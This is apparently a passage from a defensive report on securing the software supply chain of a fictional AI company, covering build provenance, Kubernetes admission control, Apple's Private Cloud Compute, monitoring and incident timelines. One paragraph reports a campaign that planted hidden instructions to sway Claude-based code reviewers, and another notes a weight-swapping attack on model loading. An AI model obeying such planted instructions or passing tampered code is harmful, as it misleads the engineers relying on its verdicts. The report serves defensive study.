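SLSA finds that the attack broke three of the Level 3 isolation rules. An earlier build planted false entries in a cache that the release build used, the earlier build's influence persisted into the release build, and the release build's own steps could access the signing identity. A platform that enforced the cache rule would have stopped the attackers before they reached the token.

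Keeping the token out of reach would have given less protection. It would have blocked this attack, because the workflow never reached its own publishing step. But if the attackers' code had passed the tests, that step would have published and signed the poisoned packages. Digests alone don't solve the cache problem either. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that a digest can confirm that a cached file has the requested contents, but not that a trusted party produced it.

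### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the artifact has not changed since someone with access to the named key or identity signed it. A build record also identifies the platform, repository and workflow used to build it. In TanStack's case, all of this information was accurate, and the packages did come from a run of its release workflow on its main branch.

Signatures and provenance do not show that the code is what its developers intended. StepSecurity told reporters that provenance identifies the pipeline but does not show whether the pipeline behaved properly. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* warns that an attestation from a poorly protected workflow "just faithfully records a compromised build". Signatures do not reveal accidental flaws either. For example, an old version of Linden's gateway with a known security hole keeps its valid signature.

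In August 2026, after the TanStack attack, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generating tool for web developers, again with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Customers who treat an attestation as a safety check will probably keep installing such packages.

### Which defences would have helped

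Owners can strengthen signing with stricter checks on the builder, isolated builds, signed records of code review, and independent rebuilding. The table applies these controls to attacks described earlier and to one hypothetical case. Its answers are judgements based on the published details, and they assume that someone checked the results before using the software.

| Attack | Record from the expected builder | Isolated build | Record of two-person review | Independent rebuild |
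|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: upload with a stolen token | Yes | No, since the attackers skipped the build | No | Yes |
| Trivy: altered release workflow | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| SolarWinds: altered build machine | No | Yes, unless the intruders controlled the platform itself | No | Yes, if the build is reproducible |
| TanStack: poisoned cache | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two stolen developer accounts | No | No | No | No |

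Isolation deals most directly with what happened at TanStack, but builds that cannot share a cache take longer. On GitHub's Level 3 route, isolation also shifts trust to the people who control the shared workflow. They can affect every project that uses it, so a company has to protect that workflow at least as well as its own code.

A record of code review would not have exposed the TanStack attack, because the commits on the main branch were genuine and the attackers added their files during the build. Such a record is more useful if a thief merges a change with an administrator's account, but it would not expose a thief who controls two developers' accounts.

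Some simpler measures would have stopped the attack earlier. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack stopped using the dangerous trigger, switched off its build caches and pinned its actions to exact commits. An alert when a failed run publishes packages could also have shortened the exposure. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard step for fetching code to refuse common forms of the unsafe pattern by default, and it planned to add the same protection to older versions in July. Workflows that follow a movable version tag can receive this fix automatically, but those pinned to an exact commit, as security advisers otherwise recommend, have to be updated.

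Independent rebuilding is the only measure in the table that could have exposed all four real attacks. Someone outside the original pipeline builds the artifact again from the same source and compares the digests. Homebrew did part of this by accident when it built Trivy itself and produced a clean copy. Even if the digests differ, customers can use the rebuilder's copy to avoid any tampering in the original pipeline. But a rebuild reproduces any malicious code in the source, and if it downloads the same compromised package, both copies will be compromised.

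### Rebuilding GPU inference software

Comparing digests works only if a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce identical files. Go comes close to this for the packages it distributes. According to SLSA, developers can independently reproduce what Go's download service provides, and a public checksum database ensures everyone gets the same contents.

Many builds produce different output from the same source code for mundane reasons. A compiler may write the current time into a file, or a program may list files in whatever order the disk returns them. Linden could fix most of these problems in its gateway and filters, which are ordinary software, by pinning the versions of its build tools and removing the timestamps.

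There is little public evidence on how often inference engines for graphics processors (GPUs) come out identical when built twice from the same source. Linden can probably get identical builds of the engine's own source by fixing the compiler version, the type of chip and every build option. The extra machine time should be manageable. If the engine takes four hours to compile and Linden releases it twice a month, a second build on separate machines adds eight machine-hours a month. Different administrators should control the two sets of machines, since otherwise one stolen account could alter both builds.

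If the digests differ, the engineers can compare the builds file by file. If only three of 400 files differ, they have a short list to examine, though they may still need days to find out whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a planted change.

GPU makers supply some of the engine's libraries only in compiled form, without the source, so Linden cannot rebuild them and has to rely on the maker's signature and published digests. Rebuilding the model weights is also impractical, because it would mean repeating the training run, which is expensive and would rarely produce exactly the same numbers.

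Some engines also produce part of their code on the server, by compiling small GPU programs at start-up or by timing several versions and keeping the fastest. Slight differences in timing can lead two uncompromised servers to choose different versions, so comparing digests would raise false alarms. Linden could avoid this by compiling and tuning once for each type of chip in a controlled build, signing the results and loading the same files on every server. Servers that differed from the one used for tuning would lose some speed, but Linden could then treat any code compiled on a production server as suspicious.

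## Allowing only reviewed code into the serving path

The signatures and build records on Linden's gateway image offer no protection until a program checks them. Admission control checks them at deployment and refuses code that fails a stated policy. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a 2020 Google book, explains that the production system should check the software as well as who is deploying it, because an engineer with permission to deploy can make a mistake and a thief can use the engineer's account.

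### From request to decision

Linden's cluster runs on Kubernetes, where deployment instructions go to a program called the API server. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes how the API server intercepts requests to create, update or delete something. It passes those that match the operator's criteria to an admission webhook, a separate program that can reject them. At Linden, deploying a new gateway takes six steps:

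1. The deploy job asks the API server to run the gateway image.
2. The API server passes the request to the webhook, which looks up the image's digest. If the request contains only a name, such as "gateway, version 41", the webhook replaces the name with the digest, so nobody can swap the image after the check.
3. The webhook fetches the image's attestations and checks their signatures against keys it already trusts.
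4. It confirms that the attestations name this digest, since a thief could attach a genuine record from another image.
5. It compares the remaining details with Linden's policy, which requires a build from the main branch, by the release workflow, within the last 60 days.
6. The API server accepts or refuses the request and logs the decision.

Spradlin and colleagues suggest an age limit like the one in Linden's policy, which keeps out old versions with known flaws. The limit also stops engineers from rolling back to a three-month-old version, which they may want to do during an outage.

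A real system has more possible outcomes than allowing or blocking code. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*, a guide to Google's managed Kubernetes service, lists four special cases that the service logs. The table includes these cases and ordinary admission.

| Outcome | Reason | Does the image run? |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | The image met the policy | Yes |
| Blocked | The image violated the policy | No |
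| Dry run | The image violated a policy that the operator is only testing | Yes |
| Break-glass | Someone used the emergency bypass | Yes |
| Fail open | The check was unavailable or took too long | Yes, and nobody knows whether it met the policy |

In three of the five cases, an image can therefore run without passing the check. The operator has to set alerts for those log entries, because the service will appear to work normally.

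The check also has to run at a point every deployment passes through, which Spradlin and colleagues call a choke point. In Kubernetes, the machines that run containers should accept instructions only from the control plane, the part of the cluster that includes the API server. Otherwise, a thief who reaches one of those machines can start a container there directly, without any request going to the webhook.

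### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google's version of this check is called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is the software that runs Google's services across its data centres, and it launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Before Borg starts a job, BAB tests the job's code and configuration against a policy for that service. Google (2019) publicly introduced BAB as a defence against employees who misuse their access and outsiders who steal an employee's credentials.

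Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes three default requirements. Google must be able to trace the image to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The build must come from a specified place in the source repository, which generally means a second engineer reviewed the code. Any configuration supplied at deployment, including command-line flags, must go through the same review, so an engineer can't combine approved code with an unreviewed flag that turns off a safeguard.

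Borg's central controller also issues the certificate that a job uses to prove its identity to other Google services. The controller checks the job with BAB first, even if the person or program requesting it has permission to deploy. A job that fails the check does not start and gets no certificate, so it cannot use the service's access to customer data. Google describes this as a move from trusting a job's identity to trusting specific reviewed code. Previously, a database that trusted a service also had to trust every engineer who could run a job under that service's name.

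BAB rechecks jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since deployment or an engineer may have used the emergency procedure. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners. Google Cloud does not describe an automatic shutdown, so a malicious job that got in through the emergency procedure might keep running until someone stopped it.

Engineers can set a flag to override enforcement in an emergency or if BAB itself fails. They have to submit a justification, which BAB logs with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. BAB also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Spradlin and colleagues add that emergency deployments should be rare, because auditors may otherwise be unable to tell malicious ones from legitimate ones.

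Nobody can quietly edit a service's policy, because a policy change is itself a code change that needs review. But services without sensitive data may run under looser rules, and a few others have approved exceptions, which can include turning BAB off. Google also says it often lacks the same review controls for every change outside developers make to the open-source code it imports.

Google Cloud makes an exception for machine-learning code, saying that its iterative development is poorly suited to human review before deployment. Google uses "alternative controls" instead, which it does not describe. The exception is understandable, as researchers may run dozens of small variations in a day, but it matters to AI companies because research jobs often have access to model weights. If Linden exempted its training jobs from admission control and let them write to the registry, a thief could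 use one of those jobs to replace the weights that customers receive.

These accounts all come from Google. None gives a count of blocked attacks or emergency deployments, so they are better evidence of how BAB works than of how much it prevents.

### Introducing the check without stopping releases

Google began its rollout in dry-run mode, according to Lees and Chuvakin. This avoided disruption and exposed problems such as outdated software, but the operations team spent more time fixing violations than preventing them. For new projects, Google now uses dry runs only briefly, to confirm that the rules are correct, and then enforces them.

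The two authors also advise writing policies for a whole part of the organization, so that new projects fall under them automatically. They recommend first requiring a signature from the trusted build system, then adding conditions such as a vulnerability scan. A central platform team can maintain the policies while teams add their own checks.

Most Google teams already used the same repository, review process, build system and deployment system, an advantage many companies lack. Even so, Google Cloud reports that success depended most on finding someone in each product group to lead the change. Google began with a few volunteers who saw immediate benefits, and later made BAB mandatory. Linden has one repository and one pipeline, so it could probably move faster than a larger company that has acquired several of each.

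Google's early design was slow. The build system uploaded its records to a database, and BAB looked them up by digest at deployment. Different builds can produce identical files, such as empty ones, and their records then all share a digest. Spradlin and colleagues describe an error message saying that none of 497,129 records met the policy. The check was supposed to take 100 milliseconds but took several orders of magnitude longer.

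Uploads to the database could also fail without warning, and the policy engine then rejected legitimate software without its developers knowing why. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the build record with the artifact, which is faster and makes clear which record applies. They also abandoned an early policy language that was flexible but could not produce useful error messages. Useful error messages also help security, because engineers who cannot work out why a deployment failed are more likely to use the emergency bypass.

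### Equivalents for Kubernetes

Companies outside Google can buy or install similar checks. Google Cloud sells a product, also called Binary Authorization, for its Kubernetes service and several related platforms. Microsoft's Azure has a preview feature that verifies that a cluster runs only signed images. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* describes an open-source tool that checks both signatures and attestations. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes another open-source tool, from the project whose signing service Linden uses.

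| System | What it can require | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Binary Authorization | Signed attestations for the exact digest | Checks on images already running are a preview feature and only log violations |
| Azure's Image Integrity | A signature on the image | A preview feature; a signature alone does not identify the source branch |
| Kyverno | An attestation that names the repository, branch and reviewers | The operator has to produce a trustworthy review record |
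| Sigstore's Policy Controller | Signatures or attestations from named identities | By default, covers only the parts of a cluster that opt in |

Kyverno's review check comes closest to Google's default policy. An example policy in Kyverno's documentation admits an image only if a signed record lists the expected repository, branch and reviewers.

Sigstore's controller admits an image only if it passes every policy that matches it, but a signature from any one approved signer is enough to satisfy a policy. Suppose Linden lists its release workflow and an old build server as signers in the same policy. A thief who controls only the old server can then sign an image that the policy accepts. To require both signatures, Linden can put each signer in a separate policy.

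Sigstore's controller leaves another gap because, by default, it checks only namespaces that carry a particular label. Namespaces are the separate areas into which Kubernetes divides a cluster for different teams or programs. Someone who can create a namespace can leave the label off and run an unsigned image there. Operators can instead have the controller check every namespace except those they exclude, though Sigstore warns that this may cause problems for the cluster's own system programs.

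#### When the check is unavailable

An operator has to decide whether the cluster should admit images unchecked (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed) if the webhook stops responding. *Failing Closed*, from the open-source policy tool Open Policy Agent, warns that failing closed makes the availability of the cluster's control plane depend on the webhook.

If Linden's webhook works 99.9% of the time, it is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Under a fail-open rule, a thief could deploy anything during those hours, and might try to cause an outage by overloading the webhook. Under a fail-closed rule, Linden cannot release fixes during an outage, and Kubernetes cannot replace copies of the gateway lost with a failed machine, because each replacement needs a new request to the API server. Linden runs several copies of the webhook on different machines. It uses the fail-closed rule for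 the serving stack but accepts fail-open for its internal test tools.

A webhook that runs inside the cluster can also block its own recovery. If every copy of it stops, the API server may be unable to get approval to start a new one. Open Policy Agent's emergency procedure is to delete the setting that makes the API server call the webhook. Anyone with an administrator's credential can always do this, including someone who stole it.

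### Protecting the policy from administrators

Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook configurations through webhooks, because a faulty webhook could then lock everyone out. As a result, anyone with enough permissions can delete the policies. Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged this in May when it introduced an early version of a remedy. As with branch protection, a thief with an administrator's account could switch off Linden's admission policy just long enough to deploy an altered gateway.

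The remedy is to keep the most important policies in files on the API server's disk. The API server loads them before it handles any request, and nobody can change or remove them through the Kubernetes interface. These policies can also block the deletion of ordinary ones. The feature reached beta in version 1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026).

This moves the power to disable the check to whoever can write to that disk. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-5793* notes other limits. A cluster with three API servers needs the files on all three, and Kubernetes does not synchronize them. Administrators cannot view the file-based policies through the normal interface, but each server publishes a hash of its configuration, which a monitoring program can use to detect a server that differs. At a managed service, the cloud provider controls the disk, so customers depend on it to offer the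 feature.

Strictness also has a drawback here, because the API server will not start if a policy file contains an error. If someone introduces the error while the server is running, the server keeps using the last valid version and logs the failure. Operators should therefore test a new file before the next restart, which may come during an outage.

An emergency bypass can be easier for an attacker to use than the policy is to change. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that an engineer bypasses Binary Authorization by adding a label to the description of the program to run. The service always logs this. Linden's deploy job writes these descriptions, so a thief with its credential could add the label too. Linden could prevent this with a second policy that accepts the label only from the accounts of on-call engineers.

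Lees and Chuvakin recommend dividing control over admission among three Google Cloud projects, one for the policy, one for the list of approved signers and one for the attestations. If different people administer each project, one stolen account can't both forge an approval and change the rule that requires it. The webhook also needs care, because incorrect use of admission controllers could even give an attacker access to the cluster, according to a threat model from Kubernetes (2022).

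### Removing direct routes to production

Admission control tests what arrives at the cluster. Linden can also reduce the number of people and programs that can send anything.

#### Clusters that pull approved state

Linden's deploy job holds a credential that lets it push changes to the cluster. In pull-based deployment, a program inside the cluster instead reads the approved settings from a repository, usually every few minutes, and updates the cluster to match. Argo CD and Flux are widely used open-source examples. The pipeline no longer needs a cluster credential, so a thief who controls a runner cannot use one to deploy.

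The program can also undo changes that someone makes directly in production. A pull-based system that managed the cryptocurrency company's start-up settings could have reversed UNC4899's edit at its next comparison, though any containers that started before then would already have run the backdoor.

Spradlin and colleagues similarly recommend that the deployment process accept only settings from version control that a coworker has reviewed. This lets a company reuse its code review process instead of building a separate approval system for production. They observe that engineers who would never ship a program built from uncommitted code may deploy an uncommitted settings change without hesitation.

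With pull-based deployment, anyone who can write to the repository's main branch controls production. A repository administrator who can merge alone can therefore deploy alone. A cluster administrator can pause the program or point it at another repository, so Linden requires two people for either action. Pull-based deployment also slows urgent changes, which must wait for a merge and the next comparison, so engineers still need an emergency route for tasks such as moving traffic away from a failing server.

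#### No standing human access

Google's "Zero Touch" effort aims to remove direct human access to production by having engineers act through tools that make predictable, controlled changes. Linden could give its engineers a tool that can only restart the gateway, rather than an account that can also replace its code. A thief who stole an engineer's session could then interrupt the service but not alter its replies.

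Google says this approach needs extensive automation, new safe interfaces and a resilient system for approval by several people. A small company may find that too expensive for every task. It can start by building tools for its most frequent tasks and grant wider access for an hour at a time when no tool exists. The people who maintain the tools hold considerable power, so their changes need the same review as the gateway's code.

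Spradlin and colleagues suggest listing every path by which an administrator could make a change without review, such as editing the pipeline's settings directly or logging in to a build machine. Each path needs its own block. If a company protects its repository and cluster but leaves remote login open on the build machines, a thief can still make unreviewed changes through those machines.

#### Approval by several people

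Some actions are too rare or too varied for a specialized tool. Linden requires two people to change the admission policy, add a trusted signer or use the emergency bypass on the gateway. One engineer makes the request, and the system carries it out only after another approves the exact action. If the first engineer changes the request, the approval lapses.

Like two-person code review, the rule fails if one attacker controls both accounts. It also has to work at any hour, so Linden needs a second engineer on call. If the approval system depended on the cluster it protects, an outage could leave nobody able to approve the repair. Linden therefore runs it elsewhere and keeps a sealed emergency account that alerts the whole team when used.

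### Prompts, flags, filters, adapters and weights

An admission check on a container image does not cover what the program reads after it starts. BAB's review rule applies to configuration that a job receives at deployment, and the chapter by Spradlin and colleagues does not cover later changes. But in an AI service, a prompt or a set of weights may affect the replies more than the gateway's code does.

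| Item | How it may change after the image passes | What Linden does |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The gateway reads a new version from the settings store | Stores prompts in a signed bundle and names its digest in the deployment |
| Flags | An engineer changes a value while the service runs | Lets engineers choose only between values that a colleague has already reviewed |
| Filters | Someone raises the blocking threshold | Sets an upper limit in reviewed code |
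| Adapters | The engine loads one when a customer requests it | Has the engine check the adapter's digest against a signed list |
| Weights | Someone replaces the files before the engine reads them | Names the signed manifest's digest in the deployment and checks every file before loading |

The limit on flags and filters is a compromise, because engineers still need to switch off a faulty filter quickly and a full review could take an hour. Under Linden's rule, the engineer on call can switch from the normal filter to a simpler backup but cannot turn off both, and the same limit applies to anyone who steals that engineer's account.

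The gateway and the inference engine have to enforce these rules, because prompts that the gateway fetches later don't pass through the Kubernetes webhook. Admission control still helps by ensuring that the gateway is the reviewed version, which contains the code that checks the prompt. A thief who wants to load an unsigned prompt would first have to get an altered gateway past the webhook.

An inference engine should check a model's weights shortly before using them. *PCC* (2024), comments by the security company Trail of Bits on Apple's AI servers, mentions the company's "Sleepy Pickles" attack, which swaps a model's weights as a program loads them. The attack exploits pickle, a file format that can run code when opened. Linden's engine should therefore verify a file's digest before opening it, and preferably use a format that can hold only numbers. Trail of Bits has published run-time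 attacks on machine-learning software since 2021, including one that added malicious operations to a widely used inference engine.

A server that hashes 2 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds to check 400 gigabytes of model weights. That is a minor delay for a planned release, but it also delays bringing new servers online when traffic rises suddenly. Hashing several files at once shortens the wait.

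### Remote attestation and Private Cloud Compute

All the checks described so far run on the operator's own systems, so customers have to trust that the operator left them on. Remote attestation gives customers some evidence they can check themselves. When a server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the software it loads, called measurements, and signs them with a key that the software cannot read. A customer can then verify the signature remotely and compare the measurements with those of an approved release.

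Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When it announced the system in June 2024, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build. Willison (2024) quotes its commitment that devices will send data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". Apple records the releases in a transparency log, a public list from which it cannot remove entries unnoticed.

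The user's device enforces the rule through encryption. According to a copy of Apple's text on the forum of ComputerBase, a German technology site, the device encrypts the key to each request so that only servers whose software measurements match a logged release can decrypt the request. Code signing prevents an approved server from loading unauthorized software later.

Someone who stole a deployment credential for PCC could perhaps install an altered release, but devices would refuse to use it unless it appeared in the log. Adding it to the log would expose it to every researcher who watches for new releases. The change might still affect users before anyone noticed it, but there would be a public copy of the altered software to examine, which customers of an ordinary service don't have.

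Apple also chose not to allow break-glass access to running servers. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that no privileged interface let Apple's reliability staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a severe outage. Staff have to diagnose faults from metrics and error logs that Apple has limited in advance. A company that adopts this rule will repair failures somewhat more slowly, because its engineers cannot log in to a broken server to investigate.

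Another requirement, which Apple calls non-targetability, is meant to stop an attacker from singling out one user's data, which altered code in an ordinary gateway can do.

Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips that sign the measurements and writes the device software that compares them with the log. Someone who could publish an altered operating system to users' phones could remove that comparison. PCC therefore protects users better against one stolen server credential or a rogue administrator than against a compromise of Apple's whole release process.

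#### What outsiders can check

Apple later released a research environment that runs PCC software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can use it to inspect releases, check the log for consistency, download the published programs and start a release in a virtual machine. They can also modify and debug the software. 9to5Mac reports that Apple offers up to $1 million for a flaw that lets an attacker run arbitrary code remotely.

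The research copy differs from what the servers run. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* mentions "minor modifications", and Apple says it adapted the boot process and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Researchers can look for flaws in the surrounding software, but because the copy uses demonstration models, their tests do not show how Apple's production models respond.

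Trail of Bits raised a related doubt before the launch. It cited the cryptographer Matthew Green, who found it unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release for inspection. Trail of Bits also agreed with Apple that it is difficult to show outsiders what AI software does at run time. Its comments predate the research environment, so they are questions to investigate in an audit, not audit findings.

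Other AI developers have since built similar systems. Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute for its Gemini models that November. Both use remote attestation to show that a request goes to approved software. As with PCC, attestation only identifies the software, so outsiders still need enough access to its code to judge what it does.

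Apple's check would be harder for Linden to copy than admission control, because it runs in an operating system already on the customer's device, while many of Linden's customers use a web page that Linden's own servers send at each visit. A thief who altered those servers could also remove the check from the page. Customers who connect through their own software could still verify the measurements. If Linden wanted to keep its code private, it could publish only the digest of each release. Customers could then confirm that they all received the same gateway, but they would have to trust Linden about what it contained.

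## Monitoring changes and recovering from a breach

A thief who gets past admission control, or changes a setting once an image is running, faces no further check at deployment. Linden therefore continuously compares what is running with what its staff approved while the service is up.

### Comparing the running service with the approved record

Linden reconciles its serving stack every hour, much as accountants check a bank statement against a company's books. A program outside the cluster compares what production is running with what the company approved and reports each mismatch to the engineer on call.

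| Item | What the program reads in production | Approved record |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, filters and inference engine | The digest of every running image | The digest in the signed build record of a reviewed commit |
| Start-up settings | The settings of each group of containers | The settings files on the main branch |
| System prompt and flags | The prompt's digest and each flag's current value | The signed prompt bundle and the list of permitted values |
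| Weights and adapters | The digests computed when the engine loaded the files | The signed manifest of the evaluated model |
| Access rules | Roles, trust policies and administrators in the cloud account | The last list that two people reviewed |

The comparison of start-up settings would have exposed an edit like UNC4899's at the cryptocurrency company, which left the image's digest unchanged.

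The program has to read production directly, because a thief who controlled the deploy job could make it report the expected result. An altered gateway could likewise report the approved prompt's digest while using a different prompt. Linden reads image digests from the cluster's own software, so it detects an altered gateway before relying on the gateway's reports. Remote attestation gives stronger evidence where the hardware supports it.

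An hourly comparison can miss a brief change. If a thief raises a filter's blocking threshold for 20 minutes and then restores it, there is a one in three chance that a check falls within that time. Linden therefore also matches each entry in its change logs to an approval.

Most differences have innocent causes, such as a machine that failed to update or a repair made during an outage. Linden still requires someone to explain each one and then either correct production or get the change approved. Engineers who are used to ignoring permanent mismatches will probably overlook a new one.

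Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had to do this work all at once after an intruder stole credentials from its pipeline in April 2025. Its *Grafana security update* (2025) describes an audit of every commit in its public and private repositories, then every GitHub action, then every container. The company keeps its infrastructure settings as code, which helped staff confirm that nobody had compromised a running instance. The investigation ended 16 days after the theft. A company that already reconciles every hour can start its audit from the last time everything matched, which should leave it much less to examine.

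### The records an investigator needs

Suppose the program finds a gateway image at Linden that matches no approved digest. The engineer on call has to trace it back to an account, and needs five kinds of record to do so:

- Source logs show who wrote and approved each commit, and who changed the repository's rules.
- Build logs show each pipeline run, what started it, which workflow it used and whether it succeeded.
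- Registry logs show which account uploaded an artifact or moved a name to different contents.
- Cloud logs show which identity took on a role, and who edited roles or trust policies.
- Cluster logs show each deployment and each changed setting, including uses of the emergency bypass.

An engineer can use an image's digest to trace it from the cluster log to the registry upload, then to a build run and a commit. If no build run produced the uploaded image, someone probably used a publishing token to upload it directly.

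Attackers often try to destroy this evidence. The Gheist and wfx-loot attackers, for example, deleted their pipeline runs. In February 2026, three weeks before the poisoned Trivy release, an automated attacker stole a token for Trivy's repository. StepSecurity reports that the attacker used the token to make the repository private and delete every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. Anyone whose only list of past releases was on GitHub lost that list.

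Grafana Labs engineers Andersson and Moore note in *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong* that GitHub's logs also expire. Their company copies its important GitHub logs into a separate database. In the 2025 compromise, the team declared an incident at 08:00 and understood its full extent by 11:00.

Linden streams every log entry to storage in a separate cloud account, since a nightly copy would miss runs that a thief deletes within a minute. The pipeline's credentials can add entries there but cannot change or delete them. The storage blocks all deletions until a fixed period has passed, and nobody who administers the pipeline also administers the storage. A thief who can't delete entries may try to stop new ones from arriving, so Linden also sets an alert that triggers when entries stop.

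Logs should be kept for a long time. FireEye discovered the SolarWinds backdoor about nine months after the first altered update, so a customer that kept logs for only 90 days would have had no record of how the intrusion began. Linden also limits who can read the logs, because they may contain secrets. UNC4899, for example, made a pipeline write access tokens to its log.

### Warning signals

Some events deserve an alert at once, before the next comparison. Most have an ordinary explanation too, so the table includes one for each.

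| Signal | Where it shows | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A release with no matching commit or pipeline run | Registry and source logs | An engineer published by hand |
| A failed run that published a package | Build and registry logs | A later step failed after a normal release |
| A new or edited workflow file, especially on a branch that soon disappears | Source logs | Routine maintenance |
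| A missing number in the list of runs | Build logs | Someone cleared out old runs |
| A version tag that now points to a different commit | Source logs | Some projects move tags on purpose |
| An edited cloud trust policy, or a new role or federated credential | Cloud logs | A planned infrastructure change |
| An old key in use from an unfamiliar network | Cloud and source logs | An engineer is travelling |
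| A setting changed by an account other than the deploy job's | Cluster logs | An emergency repair |

A release without a source was a clue in both the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. Socket and StepSecurity, whose analyses Robert (2026) cites, found signs of compromise in two Trivy images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6. The attackers had pushed both to Docker Hub on March 22 without a matching release on GitHub. A run that fails but still publishes, as both of TanStack's did, is rarer than a release without a source and more suspicious.

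Moved tags can be hard to spot by eye. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attackers disguised the commits behind Trivy's moved tags by copying the author, date and message of each original commit. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered releases. But the forged commits lacked GitHub's signature, and some dated 2021 had a parent commit from March 2026. A program that compared the tags with a saved list of their commit hashes would have found every change without checking these details.

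*Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on supply-chain attacks, recommends alerts for altered build parameters, pipelines started in unusual ways, and workflow changes that bypass review. It also recommends an inventory of every outside action a pipeline uses, linked to the images that each action helps build. With this inventory, Linden could find out within minutes of a public warning which of its images to distrust.

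The security company Elastic has released a free tool that examines changes to pipeline files. It searches each change for more than 50 suspicious patterns, then sends the results, the change and details about its author to Anthropic's Claude model for a verdict. The tool reads up to 10,000 characters of each file, rather than applying one limit to all the files together, because an attacker could then fill one file with harmless text to push malicious lines in another past the limit.

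Elastic tested its patterns on 19 malicious examples and only four benign ones, too few to show how often the tool would raise false alarms. By default, the tool runs when someone opens a pull request or changes a protected branch. The Gheist attackers planted workflows on new branches, so Linden would have to run the check on every branch and store it where those branches cannot alter it. Elastic also describes an automated campaign that tried to manipulate Claude-based reviewers with hidden instructions, so a benign verdict should not turn off the other alerts.

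#### Decoy credentials

A canary token is a fake credential that gives access to nothing and raises an alert when anyone tries it. Grafana Labs had placed some among its real secrets before the April 2025 theft. Andersson and Moore explain that the intruder ran a program to test which stolen secrets worked. The program tried a decoy that looked like an AWS key, and the alert reached the security team on a Saturday morning.

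Decoys produce few false alarms because no legitimate program has a reason to use them, but they only work if the thief tries one. Andersson and Moore note that the testing program the intruder used can recognize and skip one supplier's free decoys. A thief who steals a single working token and uses it for its normal purpose may never try a decoy.

### Why staged rollout misses hidden changes

In a staged rollout, an operator gives a new version to a small share of traffic and widens its use only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose Linden handles 100,000 requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 1,000, to a new gateway for the first hour. About one request in 1,000 normally times out, so the engineers expect about one timeout. If a bug makes 5% of requests time out, they will see about 50 and can withdraw the gateway before it reaches the other 99% of traffic.

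Suppose a thief alters the gateway so that it weakens the code written for one named customer. If Linden assigns whole customers to the test group at random, this customer has a 99% chance of being left out. Replies to other customers are normal, so error rates stay flat and the rollout continues. The thief could also set the change to begin a week later, when the test has ended.

Attackers have targeted their changes this narrowly. Vanderlee and Carrera describe how UNC4899 altered a cryptocurrency company's web interface to change the transactions of a single client, and stole about $1.4 billion. In early 2026, a group that had compromised the installers of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program, collected information about the computers it reached and then sent further malware only to selected targets.

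Staged rollouts also have to cover settings. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* traces a Cloudflare outage to a configuration file that crashed the company's bot-management module and took its proxy offline. A small first stage is well suited to catching such a crash. After an outage of its own, Google Cloud said that it normally enables new features region by region, starting with internal projects, and that doing so would have caught the fault. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* questions how the company could know this. Even some accidental faults get through staged rollouts, as Anthropic's did in 2025 despite its canary groups.

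Linden runs the reconciliation program before each increase in traffic, so its staged rollout gives some protection against hidden changes. An image without an approved digest then reaches at most 1% of requests, even if its replies look normal. A thief with the deploy credential might skip the stages, so a deployment that goes straight to every server also triggers an alert.

### Who noticed, and after how long

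The table gives the time to discovery for the incidents with usable timelines. Removing the malicious software usually took longer.

| Incident | Who noticed | How | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Outside: FireEye | It was investigating a breach of its own network | About nine months from the first altered update |
| Grafana Labs, April 2025 | Inside: its security team | The intruder tried a canary token | 1 hour 45 minutes from the theft |
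| Trivy, March 19, 2026 | Inside, by Aqua Security's account | Its timeline gives no trigger | About 3 hours, including containment |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Outside: a developer at FutureSearch | His computer ran out of memory | 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Outside: security researchers | They examined the new packages | About 30 minutes from the first release |
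| Grafana Labs, May 11, 2026: malware in its pipeline | Inside: its security team | Its own detection | The same day |
| Grafana Labs, May 14, 2026: theft of its code | Outside: the thieves | They demanded a ransom | About 43 hours from the start of copying |

Outsiders found the LiteLLM and TanStack releases quickly because both were public packages. Security companies scan new packages continuously, and thousands of developers install them. Vanderlee and Carrera observe that malicious open-source packages tend to be discovered much sooner than tampering with a vendor's own code or update system. From June to December 2025, for example, attackers controlled the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++.

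Outside researchers don't scan Linden's private registry. If a thief replaced the gateway there and Linden had no alerts of its own, detection might take closer to the nine months it took at SolarWinds than the half hour it took at TanStack. TanStack had no alerts of its own, and both of Grafana Labs' early detections in the table depended on monitoring the company had already set up.

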